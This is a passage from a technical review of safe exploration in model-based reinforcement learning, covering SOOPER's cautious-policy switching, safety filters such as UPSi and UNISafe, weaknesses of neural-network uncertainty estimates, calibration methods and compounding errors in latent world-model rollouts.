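where $P$ is the probability that SAILR would override the best policy, and $\varepsilon$ is the error left by the learning algorithm. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the largest possible total is 100. If $P$ is 5%, overrides can cost up to 10 points. If it is 50%, the bound is 100 and guarantees nothing.

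SOOPER reduces this loss by improving its model, since a smaller uncertainty charge lets the agent go further before the switch. To collect the necessary data, it adds an uncertainty bonus to the simulated reward $\tilde r$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(\tilde r(s_t,a_t)+(\lambda_{\text{explore}}+\lambda_{\text{expand}})\,\|\sigma(s_t,a_t)\|\big)\Big]$$

SOOPER uses one weight for learning about the task and another for enlarging the set of policies that the switching rule allows, so it doesn't need ActSafe's separate exploration phase.

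The same $\sigma$ therefore raises the reward in one formula and the cost in the other. For example, if a step has a task reward of 1, a predicted cost of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.2, then with a bonus weight of 2 and a penalty weight of 3, SOOPER assigns it a reward of $1 + 2 \times 0.2 = 1.4$ and a cost of $0.1 + 3 \times 0.2 = 0.7$.

The two formulas also measure uncertainty over different paths. The bonus covers the exploring policy's route, while the penalty covers the proposed action and the retreat that follows. The best places to explore are therefore unfamiliar ones that the agent can leave by a route it already knows well.

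In theory, the penalty weight has to be very large:

$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_x})\,\beta}{\sigma_w}$$

Here $\bar C$ is the larger of the maximum cost and a constant from the kernel, $d_x$ is the number of state dimensions, $\beta$ is the width of the confidence interval, and $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With $\bar C=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, $d_x=4$, $\beta=2$ and $\sigma_w=0.1$, $\lambda$ is 5,940. A total uncertainty of 0.0042 over the retreat would use up a budget of 25. When Wendl and colleagues varied $\lambda$ on a cart-pole task, higher values kept the agent within its budget more reliably but reduced its performance.

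### Regret during learning

A method can find an excellent final policy after performing terribly for most of its training. Cumulative regret measures performance along the way by adding up how far each episode falls short of the best safe policy $\pi^*$:

$$R(N)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi_n)\big)$$

Suppose the best safe policy earns a reward of 10 per episode. One robot explores for 50 episodes without earning anything, then earns 10 in each of the next 50. Another starts with a cautious policy that earns 6 and improves steadily to 10 over the same 100 episodes. Their final policies are equally good, but the first robot has a cumulative regret of 500 and the second about 200. ActSafe's guarantee covers only the final policy, so it would not distinguish between them.

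Wendl and colleagues' second theorem bounds SOOPER's cumulative regret:

$$R(N)\le O\big(\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N\big)$$

where $\Gamma$ is the most information the agent could gain about the dynamics, which depends on $N$. If $\Gamma$ stayed constant, quadrupling the number of episodes would halve the average regret. But $\Gamma$ grows, and the power of 7/2 makes this important. Even if $\Gamma$ were only $\ln N$, the bound on average regret would rise for about the first 1,100 episodes before it began to fall.

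Both theorems make the same kinds of assumptions about noise, smoothness and calibration as ActSafe's. They also make three assumptions about the cautious policy:

- It meets the budget from the start of an episode under every model that is plausible before learning begins.
- In every state, its expected future cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy.
- It varies its actions at random, following a Gaussian distribution cut off at the limits of the controls.

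The random variation in the cautious policy's actions matters because the agent has to learn about actions that the switching rule forbids. The proof relies on the cautious policy sometimes choosing actions similar to these by chance. With one control that ranges from −1 to 1, the constant in the regret bound grows with $e^{2/\sigma_a^2}$, where $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of the cautious policy's actions. This factor is about 3,000 for $\sigma_a=0.5$ and $5\times10^{21}$ for $\sigma_a=0.2$. A cautious policy that nearly always brakes therefore makes the bound useless, though the algorithm may still be useful.

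### From simulation to a real race car

In experiments with ensembles of neural networks, Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with SAILR and two standard methods for constrained problems. They started every method from the same cautious policy and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. They usually estimated costs and rewards by averaging 128 runs, which tests whether the expected cost stayed within the limit but doesn't show how bad the worst runs were.

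On five simulated tasks, the cautious policy came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics, such as a pole of a different length or a car model that ignored how tyres interact with the ground. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout learning on all five. On each task, it earned the most reward of the methods that stayed within the budget throughout, or matched the best of them.

In another test, the cautious policy was learned from a fixed set of 2 million recorded transitions in a Safety Gym navigation task. SOOPER again stayed within the budget and outperformed the other methods. It also learned to swing up a pole from 64-by-64-pixel greyscale images, performing nearly optimally without violating the constraint. For this task, it made its predictions in the compressed representation of an image network that Wendl and colleagues had already trained.

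The most demanding test was on a real remote-controlled car, controlled at 60 Hz, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The motors and the motion-tracking system both added delays. SOOPER started from a policy trained in a simulator and, averaged over five seeds, roughly doubled the reward over training while satisfying the constraint throughout. Hitting a tyre counted against the constraint in proportion to the car's kinetic energy, so the constraint allowed gentle contact more readily than a crash. SOOPER also improved safely when the cautious policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving instead of a simulator.

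Other tests removed or replaced parts of the method. Without the rule that ends simulated episodes at a switch, the agent got no feedback about relying on the cautious policy and still incurred high costs. With the rule, it needed the cautious policy less as training went on.

The cautious policy also helped with the task itself. In a version of the navigation task with a goal half the usual size, agents that learned from scratch failed within 200 episodes. An agent that started from a trained policy and could only brake in an emergency stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER. The cautious policy here could already reach a larger goal, which gave SOOPER useful experience to learn from.

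### Correcting one action at a time

Once SOOPER switches to the cautious policy, it follows that policy until the episode ends. A safety filter instead checks each proposed action, changes it if necessary, and lets the agent choose again at the next step. If our robot tries to approach the dark patch at 1 m/s, a filter might slow it to 0.6 m/s without cancelling the trip.

*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter called UPSi that looks for the smallest such correction. At every step, it plans a short sequence of actions and predicts the set of states each could lead to. The whole sequence must satisfy the safety constraints, stay where the model is accurate, and end where a known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. UPSi carries out the first action and then plans again.

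To decide where the model is accurate, UPSi compares the environment's noise with the disagreement in an ensemble. For one state dimension, its measure of certainty is

$$G=\frac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2+\sigma_{\text{epistemic}}^2}$$

and $G$ must be at least some threshold $\xi$. The expected information gain used by OPAX is exactly $-\tfrac12\ln G$, so the filter puts an upper limit on the quantity that OPAX maximises. With $\xi=0.5$, it forbids any step from which the robot expects to learn more than 0.35 nats. The agent can still explore, but only in small steps, as each round of data enlarges the region where the model is certain.

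Because $G$ is a ratio, noise can make a poor model look acceptable. An epistemic standard deviation of 3 cm gives $G=0.1$ when the noise is 1 cm, but $G=0.5$ on a slippery floor where the noise is 3 cm. UPSi also predicts a wider range of outcomes on the slippery floor, which partly compensates for this.

In simulations of a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a drone, run with eight random seeds, UPSi violated the constraints less than an earlier neural network filter and earned rewards similar to those of agents without a filter. However, the tested version used simpler predictions and softer constraints than the theory requires, so the formal guarantee did not apply. The planning problem is also slow to solve, which makes UPSi hard to use on a real robot.

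A filter that works from camera images has to detect dangers in the model's compressed representation. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* how such a model can miss a danger absent from its training data. Their model predicted that a simulated car driving into an unfamiliar hazard would jump to a safe place.

Their filter, UNISafe, treats high epistemic uncertainty as a failure. It learns a fallback policy that avoids both known failures and uncertain predictions, and switches to this policy whenever the proposed action would leave too little safety margin. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives results from 1,000 starting positions.

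| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe without separating out noise | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate compared with no filter, though one attempt in five still failed. When its uncertainty measure included noise, the arm failed about as often but left far more attempts unfinished. Excluding noise therefore mainly prevented unnecessary caution here.

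Seo and colleagues set the uncertainty threshold using familiar data, so that familiar trajectories seldom exceed it. This limits false alarms but gives no guarantee about how many dangers the filter will miss. On a real robot playing Jenga, they replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower, and their filter, UNISafe, prevented more collapses than a filter that accounted only for known failures.

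Two newer methods change how the filter is built. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) alternates between training a dynamics model and training a filter, and treats it as a failure if the system leaves the region where the model is certain. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns to correct actions directly, without an explicit dynamics model. Its filter intervenes less than the methods it was compared with and needs much less computation per step than conventional model-based filters. However, its safety certificate does not yet cover uncertainty about how the system behaves.

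### What the cautious policy has to handle

A cautious policy that works from the starting point may not work from everywhere the agent explores. Our robot's owner may have often watched it turn round on open floor, but never with one wheel at the edge of a stair. SOOPER has to predict the safety cost of retreating from there before anyone has tried it, so the switch depends on the uncertainty estimate in the states with the least data.

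The robot also has to detect the danger in time. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a robot that loses track of an obstacle hidden from view. Its model predicts a clear path, the planner takes it, and by the time the robot reacts, it may be too late to stop. SOOPER's test could still pass here, because it would evaluate the retreat from the same mistaken state.

A poor cautious policy can also limit what the agent learns. Suppose the best route to the door runs through a narrow corridor. The robot can drive through it safely, but its cautious policy always tries to turn round and would hit the walls. SOOPER would never let the robot enter the corridor, however accurate its model became. Wendl and colleagues acknowledge that, in such cases, SOOPER finds only the best policy from which the cautious one can always take over safely. The cautious policy does not have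 to earn much reward, though. In another navigation task, SOOPER reached optimal performance from three cautious policies that differed in conservatism and initial performance.

Finally, SOOPER relies on episodes that reset. After a switch, the cautious policy stays in control until someone or something returns the agent to a starting state with a new budget. Resetting is easy in a simulator and practical with a toy-sized car, but a rover on Mars has to continue from wherever it stopped. Wendl and colleagues list learning from a single run without resets as an open problem.

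Discounting makes a long run even harder to protect. With $\gamma=0.99$, a collision after 500 steps counts less than 1% as much as the same collision at the start. If the rover still has an appreciable budget by then, the switching rule would hardly restrict it.

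## How accurately neural networks estimate their own uncertainty

The exploration bonuses and the safety limits both start with a one-step prediction and an estimate of how far off it might be. Neural networks often underestimate this error, especially away from their training data.

### Independent weights

VIME's network treats its weights as independent, although the data usually tie them together. Take two weights whose true posterior is Gaussian, each with variance 1, and with a correlation of 0.9. The inverse of their covariance matrix is

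$$\Lambda=\frac{1}{1-0.81}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.9\\-0.9&1\end{pmatrix}$$

For an independent Gaussian $q$ with the correct means and variances $v_1$ and $v_2$, the KL divergence that variational inference minimises is, apart from a constant,

$$\frac12\sum_i\big(\Lambda_{ii}v_i-\ln v_i\big)$$

This is lowest at $v_i=1/\Lambda_{ii}=1-0.81=0.19$, so the fitted variance of each weight is 0.19, while the correct value is 1. A variance of 0.19 is what one weight would have if the agent knew the other exactly.

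A safety margin depends on the variance of the prediction, which can be too large or too small. Suppose the model predicts $x_1w_1+x_2w_2$ from the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$.

| Inputs | True variance of the prediction | Fitted variance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.19 |
| (1, −1) | 0.2 | 0.38 |

The weights have a strong positive correlation when the data have fixed their difference but not their sum. Inputs like (1, −1) are then familiar, while inputs like (1, 1) are not. The fitted model's predictive variance is a tenth of what it should be for the unfamiliar input and about twice what it should be for the familiar one. As with the robot's two wheels earlier, the approximation doesn't show which input would be more informative.

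### Overconfidence between clusters of data

Suppose our robot has driven on both sides of the dark patch but never on it. A good model would be unsure about the patch. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested this kind of uncertainty on two separated clusters of noisy points from a sine wave. They fitted a network with one hidden layer of 50 units using several methods. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that comes close to the exact posterior, gave narrow error bars at the data and wider ones in the gap between the clusters. An approximation that treats the weights as independent Gaussians gave error bars about as narrow in the gap as at the data. Both methods used the same network and prior, so the difference came from the approximation.

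A network can fit two clusters of data and still give uncertain predictions in the gap between them only if its weights vary together. Changing one weight alters the prediction everywhere, so other weights must change with it to keep the predictions at the clusters accurate. Weights that vary independently cannot do this, so training leaves little uncertainty in any of them.

The usual tests miss the problem because they pick test points at random, and most of these land close to training points. Foong and colleagues instead sorted standard data sets by one input, trained on the outer two thirds and tested on the middle third. Networks with independent weights were among the best on the random splits, but on the new splits they failed catastrophically on two data sets, about as badly as ordinary networks with no weight uncertainty. Only the linearised Laplace approximation did well on the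 random splits and avoided catastrophic failure on the new ones. This old technique measures how sharply the loss curves around a trained network's weights and keeps the correlations between them. It has to invert a matrix with one row per weight, so doubling the number of weights takes about eight times as much computation.

A second paper proves that part of the problem is unavoidable. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, consider a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units and independent Gaussian weights. Let $p$ and $q$ be inputs on a line through the origin, one on each side, and let $r$ be a point between them that is closer to the origin than either. Then

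$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)]\le\mathrm{Var}[f(p)]+\mathrm{Var}[f(q)]$$

If the standard deviation is 1 cm at both ends, it can be at most 1.4 cm in between, regardless of the prior or the length of training. The theorem also covers some lines parallel to an input axis, but not every line.

The limit is tighter for Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units and uses the spread of the resulting predictions as its uncertainty. When dropout leaves the inputs alone, the first-layer weights are fixed, and the variance is

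$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]=\sum_i\mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\psi(a_i(x))^2+\mathrm{Var}[b]$$

where $\psi(a_i(x))$ is the output of hidden unit $i$, $w_i$ is its output weight and $b$ is a constant. Each squared output is flat on one side and a rising parabola on the other. A sum of such curves can have a dip in the middle but never a hump, so the variance between two points never exceeds the larger of the two. If the output weights were correlated, the formula would gain terms that can be negative, and a hump would be possible.

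VIME's dynamics model has one hidden layer of this kind for the classic control tasks and SwimmerGather, so the first theorem applies there. It does not apply to the locomotion models, which have two hidden layers. Foong and colleagues prove that two layers are enough, in principle, for independent weights to produce any continuous pattern of means and variances. In their construction, one hidden unit supplies the mean and another outputs the desired standard deviation, which is multiplied by an output weight with mean 0 and variance 1.

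Training did not find such solutions. Along a line joining two clusters, the variational and dropout networks often gave a standard deviation about ten times too small in the gap and somewhat too large at the clusters, and adding layers did not help. When training started from weights that already gave the right uncertainty in the gap, optimising the variational lower bound removed it, so the training objective is at least part of the cause.

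Farquhar, Smith and Gal are more hopeful in *Liberty or Depth* (2020), arguing that deep networks do not need correlated weights. They show that networks with 100 units per layer represent uncertainty in a gap in the data better as they get deeper. The two groups disagree partly because they ran different tests. Farquhar and colleagues looked at image classification and at distributions over weights, while Foong and colleagues compared predictions with nearly exact ones on small regression problems. A dynamics model for a simple robot is closer to those regression problems.

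### Exploring with the wrong uncertainty

Overconfidence in gaps in the data can make exploration worse than random. Foong and colleagues showed this using 11,934 measurements of ship propulsion, each with 14 inputs. A model started with five random points, then 50 times added the point it was most uncertain about. The table gives its error on separate test data, where always predicting the average would score about 1.

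| Model | Hidden layers | Error with most uncertain points | Error with random points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 1 (infinitely wide) | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Independent Gaussian weights | 1 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Independent Gaussian weights | 4 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Dropout | 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout | 3 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

Choosing uncertain points cut the Gaussian process's error by two thirds but made the one-layer networks far worse. The network with independent weights took no points from many clusters, including all those nearest the centre of the data, and too many from the outside.

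VIME is partly protected from a network's overconfidence in gaps in its training data because it measures information gain after the agent acts. Its shortcut bonus is roughly proportional to the variance of the prediction times the squared error, so a robot that strays into a gap and predicts badly can still earn a large bonus. An agent that used the same network to plan ahead would expect to learn little there and would stay away.

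### Ensembles and Gaussian processes

Ensembles do not assume independent weights, but their members can agree even when the estimate is uncertain. Suppose our robot measures how far it rolls in four runs, and the noise in each measurement has a standard deviation of 2 cm. The average of the four then has a standard deviation of 1 cm. Ten models that each estimate the distance by averaging the same four measurements get identical answers, so their disagreement is zero instead of 1 cm.

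Neural networks disagree somewhat more, because each starts from different random weights. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, note that this disagreement measures the randomness of training but misses how the answer would have changed with different data. To measure both, they trained 10 networks on each of 20 new data sets. Every method they tested underestimated the spread of these 200 networks, including a ten-member ensemble and ensembles whose members each train on a different resampling of the data. MAX trains its ensemble in a similar way to the latter.

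An ensemble also misses errors that all its members share. Suppose a robot stops 10 cm short whenever it crosses the edge of a carpet, with a noise standard deviation of 1 cm, but every model smooths over the edge and misses the shortfall. If the models also learn the noise level, they set its variance there to about $10^2+1^2=101$ cm², because that best fits their errors. The total uncertainty is then about right, but the ensemble counts all of it as noise. Jiménez and colleagues found that an ensemble fitted to a curve that changes quickly on one side similarly overestimated aleatoric uncertainty and underestimated epistemic uncertainty.

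The mistake affects both uses of the estimate. An agent looking for information would treat the carpet edge like television static and move on. A safety penalty based only on disagreement would add nothing there. UPSi's measure of certainty, the noise variance divided by the total variance, would be 1 when it should be about 0.01. The wide predicted range would still give the filter some protection.

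Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds in safety-critical work, and checking separately for bias with held-out data or expert knowledge. A safety limit needs an upper bound on uncertainty, so it is dangerous that these estimates err on the low side.

More recent tests also found overconfidence in gaps between training data. In 2026, Diaz-Bone and colleagues fitted a ten-member ensemble to clustered points, and its uncertainty collapsed between the clusters. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) tested ensembles, dropout and networks that predict their own uncertainty. It concludes that uncertainty will not be greatest where there are no data unless the prior or the training penalty makes it so.

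A Gaussian process states this assumption openly, in its kernel. With a common smooth kernel and one noiseless measurement at distance $r$, the remaining variance, as a fraction of the prior variance, is

$$1-e^{-r^2/\ell^2}$$

The length scale $\ell$ is the distance over which the designer expects the floor to change. Half a metre from the measurement, the standard deviation is 47% of its prior value if $\ell$ is 1 m, but 99% if $\ell$ is 25 cm. The formula uses the measurement's location but not its result, so a surprising reading doesn't widen the interval unless the designer also refits the kernel. Gaussian processes are the best of these methods at keeping uncertainty high in gaps between measurements, but a kernel that is too smooth would make the robot overconfident at the top of the stairs.

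### Networks that predict their own uncertainty

Ensembles take a lot of computation, so researchers have also tried training a single network to output its own uncertainty, an approach called evidential deep learning. For the lever with unknown odds, such a network would output a whole distribution $Q$ over the payout probability $\theta$. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that the usual training does not reward a network for outputting its real uncertainty.

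The training data contain payouts and failures, but never the true value of $\theta$. Designers therefore average an ordinary loss over $Q$. With squared error, and an outcome $y$ of 1 for a payout and 0 for a failure, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(\theta-y)^2\big]=(\bar\theta-y)^2+\mathrm{Var}_Q(\theta)$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the mean of $Q$. Any spread in $Q$ adds to the loss, so the network does best to be certain. Three payouts in four pulls and 750 in 1,000 both lead it to conclude that $\theta$ is exactly 0.75.

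The standard remedy adds a penalty to the loss for every training example, equal to $\lambda$ times the KL divergence of $Q$ from a uniform distribution. With a logarithmic loss and a fraction $\hat p$ of payouts, the best output is then

$$Q=\mathrm{Beta}\Big(1+\frac{\hat p}{\lambda},\ 1+\frac{1-\hat p}{\lambda}\Big)$$

The number of pulls doesn't appear in this formula, so with $\lambda=0.1$ the network's confidence is always at the level that ten pulls would justify. The table shows the standard deviation of the belief about $\theta$ when half the pulls pay out.

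| Pulls | Exact posterior | Network without penalty | Network with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.224 | 0 | 0.139 |
| 10 | 0.139 | 0 | 0.139 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0 | 0.139 |

This would also spoil exploration, because the expected information gain from another pull stays at 0.04 nats forever.

Bengs and colleagues require that uncertainty fall on average as data accumulate, and that the belief converge on the truth. They prove that the loss fails without a penalty, and also with one if $\lambda$ is too small or too large. The proofs do not settle whether some value in between could work.

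Their simulations look better than their theorems. With $\lambda=10$ and a fair coin, the entropy of the output was 8.19 bits after 1,000 tosses, 6.53 after 10,000 and 4.87 after 100,000. Each tenfold increase in tosses lowered the entropy by 1.66 bits, so the distribution narrowed by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, as it would with exact Bayesian updating. This suggests that the simulation counted the penalty once for the whole data set. VIME's lower bound also has a single KL term for all its data, and ensembles do not predict a distribution $Q$, so the argument does not apply to either.

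Later work strengthened the criticism. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a wide class of these methods, the network learns a target that does not depend on the amount of data. The paper concludes that such networks mainly detect unfamiliar inputs. Its proposed fix trains the network to imitate models fitted to resampled data, which takes more computation. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to regression and count data, and again finds that the outputs do not match the uncertainty they are supposed to represent.

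Defenders make a more modest case for the method. Meinert and colleagues advise practitioners to use it as a heuristic that gives a reasonable proxy for uncertainty, according to *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026). Liu, Gao and colleagues show in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) that the training loss follows from a form of Bayesian updating in which the designer chooses how much each observation counts. They accept that the resulting uncertainty would remain even with unlimited data, and interpret it as something other than uncertainty about the network's weights. Neither defence establishes that the estimated uncertainty is the right size, which a safety limit would require.

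### Testing calibration and repairing it

A designer can test calibration on transitions that the model did not train on by dividing the size of each prediction error by its predicted standard deviation. If the predictions are Gaussian and well calibrated, 95% of these scaled errors are below 1.96. If only 80% are, the model is overconfident. Because the observed outcomes include noise, the predicted standard deviation must include it too, so this test cannot check epistemic uncertainty alone.

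Wendl and colleagues suggest correcting a poorly calibrated model with Kuleshov and colleagues' 2018 method, which estimates how often the model's intervals at each stated probability contain the true value. For example, if the model's 95% intervals contain the true value 80% of the time and its 99.5% intervals contain it 95% of the time, the agent uses the 99.5% intervals when it needs 95% coverage.

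Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that does not depend on the model being good. It sorts the scaled errors of $n$ held-out transitions and picks the one in position

$$k=\big\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\big\rceil$$

where $\alpha$ is the acceptable failure rate. It then makes every interval that many standard deviations wide on each side. If the next transition comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its scaled error is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. The interval therefore contains the truth with a probability of at least $k/(n+1)$. With 99 transitions and $\alpha=0.05$, the method uses the 95th smallest error. A failure rate of one in a thousand takes at least 999 held-out transitions.

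The coverage guarantee holds on average over all transitions. If 5% of transitions happen near the stairs, the intervals could miss the true outcome every time there and still contain it 95% of the time overall.

Exploration also breaks the condition that the next transition comes from the same source. Suppose the robot's model gives a standard deviation of 1 cm everywhere, but the correct value is 1 cm on the checked floor and 10 cm on the dark patch. A test on data from the floor would show no problem, yet on the patch the 95% interval would contain the true value only about 16% of the time. Multiplying every standard deviation by the same number can't fix this, because only the estimates for the patch are too small.

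Choosing policies by their cost bounds makes bound errors more common among the policies the robot runs. Suppose the robot considers 100 untried policies that all exceed the safety budget, and each has a cost bound that is valid 95% of the time. On average, up to five will pass the safety check. Those are the only new policies the robot can run, and all of them are unsafe.

A designer can recalibrate after each episode, but the robot has to take the risk before the new data arrive. In the theory behind SOOPER, a correction can come too late to help, because Wendl and colleagues keep only the dynamics that lie inside the confidence intervals of every episode so far. If the robot's first interval for a roll is 3.5 to 4.5 cm, and better data later give 4.6 to 5.4 cm, no value lies in both. Their proof excludes this case by assuming that the intervals are always valid.

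### Ranking places and bounding errors

Researchers often test only whether uncertainty estimates are in the right order. Diaz-Bone and colleagues used two such scores. One measures how reliably unfamiliar states get a higher uncertainty than familiar ones, and the other is the correlation between uncertainty and actual error. Dividing every estimate by ten would change neither score. Jürgens and colleagues similarly point out that detecting unusual inputs and choosing which data to collect, the tasks where these methods have succeeded, require only relative uncertainty. Good results on such tests are evidence that a method can guide exploration, but not that its safety bounds are valid.

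Exploration tolerates some errors in the order too. If the uncertainty estimate for a place is too high, the agent goes there, collects data and corrects it. If the estimate is too low, the agent may never go, which is how the one-layer networks missed whole clusters of the ship data. Underestimates are therefore more harmful than overestimates for both exploration and safety, and they are also the error these studies find most often in unfamiliar places.

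Ensembles have still been good enough to guide exploration in simple tasks, as the results of Caron and colleagues and OPAX showed. One likely reason is that gaps in the data close quickly when there are few dimensions. MountainCar has two state dimensions and one action dimension, so dividing each into ten intervals gives only 1,000 cells, and VIME collects 5,000 steps before its first policy update.

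There is less evidence for safety. SOOPER's results show that ensemble disagreement can support a working safety margin once the penalty weight is tuned. The experiments measured costs and rewards, not how often the true next state fell inside the ensemble's intervals.

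## Uncertainty in long predictions and image-based models

To predict the cost of a whole run, a model has to look many steps ahead. After the first step, it starts from its own last prediction instead of a real state, so any error carries over into the next prediction. Accurate one-step intervals therefore don't guarantee an accurate estimate of the error after 50 steps, especially in models that learn from camera images.

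### How errors compound

Let $e_k$ be the distance between the predicted and the true state after $k$ steps. Suppose that the model, starting from a correct state, is off by at most $\varepsilon$ after one step. Suppose also that it moves any two states at most $L$ times as far apart. Then

$$e_{k+1}\le L\,e_k+\varepsilon$$

The first term is the old error carried forward and the second is the new one. Starting from a correct state, the error after $H$ steps is at most

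$$e_H\le\varepsilon\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}$$

or $H\varepsilon$ if $L=1$. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits a bound of this kind to Asadi and colleagues (2018), and *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) proves one for latent dynamics models. With a one-step error of 1 cm, the bound gives:

| $L$ | After 15 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.9 cm | 9.9 cm |
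| 1 | 15 cm | 50 cm |
| 1.1 | 32 cm | 11.6 m |

The bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is small everywhere, even when $L$ is below 1. A model with such an $L$ looks the safest because it pulls different starting points together, which makes old errors fade. But two robots standing still in different parts of a room stay apart, so a model that pulls their predicted positions together is wrong about at least one of them.

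Training a model on its own rollouts can reduce compounding errors. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested this on recorded data from a four-legged robot. At a horizon of 368 steps, rollout training beat one-step training on all ten held-out episodes, but it did worse at predicting a single step. Choosing the model with the best one-step accuracy may therefore lead to worse long predictions.

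### Predicting in a compressed representation

A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, but it doesn't show how fast a robot is moving or what is behind a sofa. Under such partial observation, the agent receives only part of the state and has to remember or infer the rest.

Dreamer, a family of agents by Hafner and colleagues, handles this with a latent dynamics model called a recurrent state-space model. As *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains, its internal state has two parts. A recurrent network updates the first part, $h_t$, which serves as memory. The second part, $z_t$, is random and represents what the memory leaves uncertain. At each step:

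1. The network updates $h_t$ from the previous internal state and action.
2. The model predicts a distribution for $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone.
3. When the new image $o_t$ arrives, an encoder uses it to correct that distribution.
4. Decoders reconstruct the image and the reward $r_t$ from the internal state.

Papers call the predicted distribution the prior and the corrected one the posterior. Both describe the current state, whereas VIME's posterior describes the model's parameters. Training maximises a variational lower bound much like VIME's:

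$$\sum_t\Big(\mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln p(o_t|h_t,z_t)+\ln p(r_t|h_t,z_t)\big]-\mathbb{E}_q D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(z_t|h_t,o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_t)\big]\Big)$$

The KL term trains the model to predict the encoder's output for the next image. To imagine a future, the model skips step 3 and feeds each predicted $z_t$ into the next step. Dreamer trains its policy on these imagined rollouts.

This training doesn't require the internal state to match the physical state. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something the agent needs to know to act safely. For our robot, images of a dark carpet and a dark stairwell may differ by only a few pixels.

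### The Biased Dreams experiment

Plan2Explore, the UNISafe filter and the image-based version of ActSafe measure uncertainty by ensemble disagreement in a latent space. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested whether this disagreement tracks the error that builds up over a rollout.

The researchers trained Dreamer agents on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, running as a cheetah, running as a two-legged walker, and hopping as a one-legged robot. They used five random seeds per task and a million environment steps per run. An ensemble of five networks learned to predict the next latent state, and their disagreement served as the uncertainty estimate. The researchers also trained a decoder to recover the body's physical positions from the latent state. Adding the decoder barely affected the agents' performance.

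For each trained agent, they picked the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest. From each state, the model generated ten rollouts of 50 steps. They then ran the same actions in the simulator from the same state and measured how far the predicted body positions were from those in the simulator.

| Starting state | New images during the rollout? | Ensemble disagreement | Physical error |
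|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | No | Low and steady | Grows |
| Unfamiliar | No | High at first, then soon as low as for familiar starts | Grows |
| Familiar | Yes | Not compared | Stays low |
| Unfamiliar | Yes | Not compared | High at first, then falls |

Disagreement therefore detected an unfamiliar start but not the error that accumulated afterwards. Results were similar for the type of latent state used in later versions of Dreamer. The decoder is unlikely to be the main cause of the growing error, since it gave accurate positions when the model received images. Some of the fall in disagreement may have occurred because the starting states were chosen for extreme disagreement, and such states tend to be followed by less extreme ones, but this cannot explain why the physical error grew.

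Without new images, the model also consistently predicted more reward than the simulator gave for the same actions. Its predictions were accurate when it received images.

### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

Berger and colleagues attribute these results to an attractor, a region that rollouts tend to move towards. They projected the latent states of the best agent for each task onto a two-dimensional map and drew the average movement at each point. Rollouts from unfamiliar starts joined the main streams of movement seen in training. All five networks had plenty of training data from there, so their predictions agree, even though the real body is somewhere else. A trained agent's familiar states also tend to have high rewards, which would explain the overestimates.

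A simplified version of our robot shows how this can happen. Suppose it stands still on the dark patch, 2 m from the middle of the checked floor. Its models wrongly predict that its distance from the middle shrinks by 10% at every step, and their disagreement is 5% of the predicted distance.

| Step | Predicted distance | True distance | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 m | 2.00 m | 0 | 10 cm |
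| 1 | 1.80 m | 2.00 m | 0.20 m | 9 cm |
| 10 | 0.70 m | 2.00 m | 1.30 m | 3.5 cm |
| 50 | 0.01 m | 2.00 m | 1.99 m | 0.05 cm |

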